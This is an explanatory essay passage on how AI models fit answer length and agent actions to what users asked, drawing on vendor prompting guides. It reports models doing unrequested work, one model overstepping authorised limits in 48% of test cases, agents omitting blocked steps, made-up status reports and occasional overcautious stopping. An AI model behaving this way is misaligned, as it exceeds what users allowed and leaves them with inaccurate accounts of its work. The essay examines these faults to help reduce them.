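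Both descriptions could be true. According to Miraflow, a software vendor, Opus 4.7 adjusts the length of its answers to how complex the task seems, while earlier models' answers varied less in length. Suppose an old model writes 200 words for every question, and a new one writes 80 words for easy questions and 500 for hard ones. In a chat product where 90% of questions are easy, the new model averages 122 words and seems terse. In a coding product where 70% are hard, it averages 374 and seems wordy. Saying that one model is "more verbose" than another therefore means little unless the kind of work is specified.

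Fitting length to complexity also isn't the same as fitting it to the asker, since an easy question can need a long answer.

Anthropic's summary of safety tests for Opus 5 and its prompting guide for the model both describe a tendency toward long responses. The summary describes the model's responses in longer conversations as "lengthier and more detailed than is desirable". Those tests include requests for harmful information, where extra detail can be a problem for reasons unrelated to the reader's time. But according to the prompting guide, the model's default answers in ordinary use are also longer than those of earlier Opus models, and the reports and other documents it writes are often longer too.

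The remedy in that guide is a short instruction to be brief, with a reminder near the end if the system prompt is long. Anthropic's sample instruction tells the model to give a high-level summary unless the user specifically requests an in-depth explanation. This would help the traveller, but the novice would have to ask for details she doesn't know exist.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* suggests a better test. To keep a response short, the model should drop details "that don't change what the reader would do next". Van Rooy used nearly the same criterion to decide what an answer is worth. Anthropic also tells the model not to save words by compressing sentences into fragments, abbreviations and arrows, which makes a response shorter but slower to read. The company says that a brief instruction of this kind works as well as listing each bad habit, though it gives no figures.

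The November guide warns of the opposite problem in current models, which may finish a task and move to the next step without summarising what they did, so developers who want a summary should ask for one. The guide's list of differences between Opus 5.5 and Opus 5 doesn't mention answer length. That could mean that Opus 5.5 still writes long answers, or only that Anthropic had no advice to add.

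These guides are Anthropic's accounts of its own products, written to help customers use them. Anthropic has a reason to describe problems that customers will notice anyway, and its employees see far more use than outside researchers do. But the guides use words like "can" and "sometimes" and almost never give frequencies, so a reader can't tell whether a fault affects one task in ten or one in a thousand.

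### When the answer is work

An agent that edits files or sends messages can over-answer by doing things nobody requested. In September 2025, OpenAI added a principle to the Model Spec that an agent should act only within a scope the user has explicitly or implicitly accepted. This scope covers the actions the agent may take, its intermediate goals and what it may spend. The April 2025 edition had already made a similar distinction in its example of a user having trouble with a colleague. The assistant may suggest how to approach the colleague, but must never message them on its own initiative.

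According to Anthropic's guides, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tended to overstep in smaller ways, such as creating extra files and adding flexibility nobody had requested. The guides for Fable 5 and Opus 5, and Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, describe later models that could do either too much or too little.

| Model | Too much | Too little |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Drafts an email, tidies code or makes backups without a request | Occasionally announces a step and stops without taking it |
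| Opus 5 | Adds steps to a task, and checks its work excessively if told to check it | May report fewer bugs if told to report only serious ones |
| Fable 5.1 | Fixes nearby code and adds more tests than the change needs | Goes quiet for minutes, or sums up only its last step |

Unrequested work is sometimes welcome, since a careful programmer might also fix a bug they noticed on the way. But somebody has to review every change, and a backup or draft that the user doesn't know about can cause confusion later. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic suggests telling the model to mention such bugs in its summary and fix them only if the requested feature can't work otherwise. OpenAI wanted its models to handle the function with the probable bug the same way.

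Anthropic reports that this instruction substantially reduced unrequested additions, with no measurable change in how often the model completed its tasks. This is the most useful result in the guides because it suggests the extra work wasn't helping the requested work. However, a measure of task success doesn't count fixes outside the task, even those the user would have welcomed.

Developers can also leave these decisions to the model. In a July interview with Willison (2026), two members of the Claude Code team recommended letting Fable use its own judgement about when to write tests. The later guide for Fable 5.1 is more prescriptive and suggests keeping tests only where the task specifies them or the project already has tests for that kind of change, with roughly one test for each behaviour.

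### Reporting and stopping

Users often describe a problem without saying what they want done about it. "The nightly backup keeps failing" could be a request for a repair or an explanation. For these cases, Anthropic suggests telling Fable 5 to give only its assessment ("Report your findings and stop") and to make no changes until the user asks for them.

OpenAI's 2025 Spec instead favors acting in a related case. When a user pastes in code with its failed tests, the model should treat this as a request for a fix. The difference is reasonable if the fix appears only as text in a chat, because the user can ignore it. An agent with access to the real files has more reason to wait, because a wrong repair to a backup system could lose data, while stopping too early means the user has to send one more message.

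Claude models also make the opposite mistake, sometimes only suggesting edits when a user who asks "can you suggest some changes" wants them made. Clark's merchants faced the same choice when callers asked about closing times. Anthropic offers developers two ready-made instructions for when the user's intent is unclear, one to act by default and one to hold back. It doesn't recommend either for every developer, which seems right because a coding tool and an advice service have different users.

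On long tasks, Fable 5.1 also sometimes stops to ask permission for a step that the original request already covered. To reduce this, Anthropic suggests an instruction that starts by telling the model that the user isn't watching and can't answer questions, and says that this sentence accounts for much of the effect. It also warns that the instruction can make the model less likely to ask about requests that really are ambiguous. To limit that side effect, it suggests a second instruction to check in when different readings would lead to materially different work, which is close to the decision rule for clarifying questions.

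An agent that can't complete its task within its limits has a strong incentive to exceed them. OpenAI built a test of this based on an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The test gives a model a hard or impossible task and checks whether it oversteps its authorised limits. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. That is a large improvement on one kind of overreach, but a perfect score here wouldn't show that the model also refrains from smaller extras like tidying code. *GPT-6 Astra*, a review on the forum LessWrong, objects to broad claims about a model's alignment that rest on tests of everyday tasks.

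### Leaving out what went wrong

An agent can do the right amount of work and still report too little of it. To address this, Anthropic suggests instructing Fable 5.1 that if part of a task is blocked, it should complete every other part and report exactly what it left out and why.

Suppose somebody asks an agent to add up a year's expenses from twelve monthly files, and the August file is missing. If the agent reports the total for the other eleven months as the year's expenses, its answer is short and clear but wrong. One more sentence, saying that August is missing, would fix it. Without that sentence, the user has no sign of the gap, and they may have delegated the task to avoid opening the files themselves.

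Instructions to be brief could make this worse. Anthropic's sample instruction for Opus 5 tells the model to keep caveats short, and "August is missing" looks like a caveat. The test in the Fable 5 guide works better here, because the missing file would change what the reader does next.

Anthropic has also seen false progress reports. Its guide for Fable 5 suggests telling the model to check each claim against the result of an action before reporting it, and to say plainly if a test failed or it skipped a step. In the company's testing, this nearly eliminated made-up status reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. Such an instruction will usually make a report longer, since describing failed tests takes more words than saying "the tests pass."
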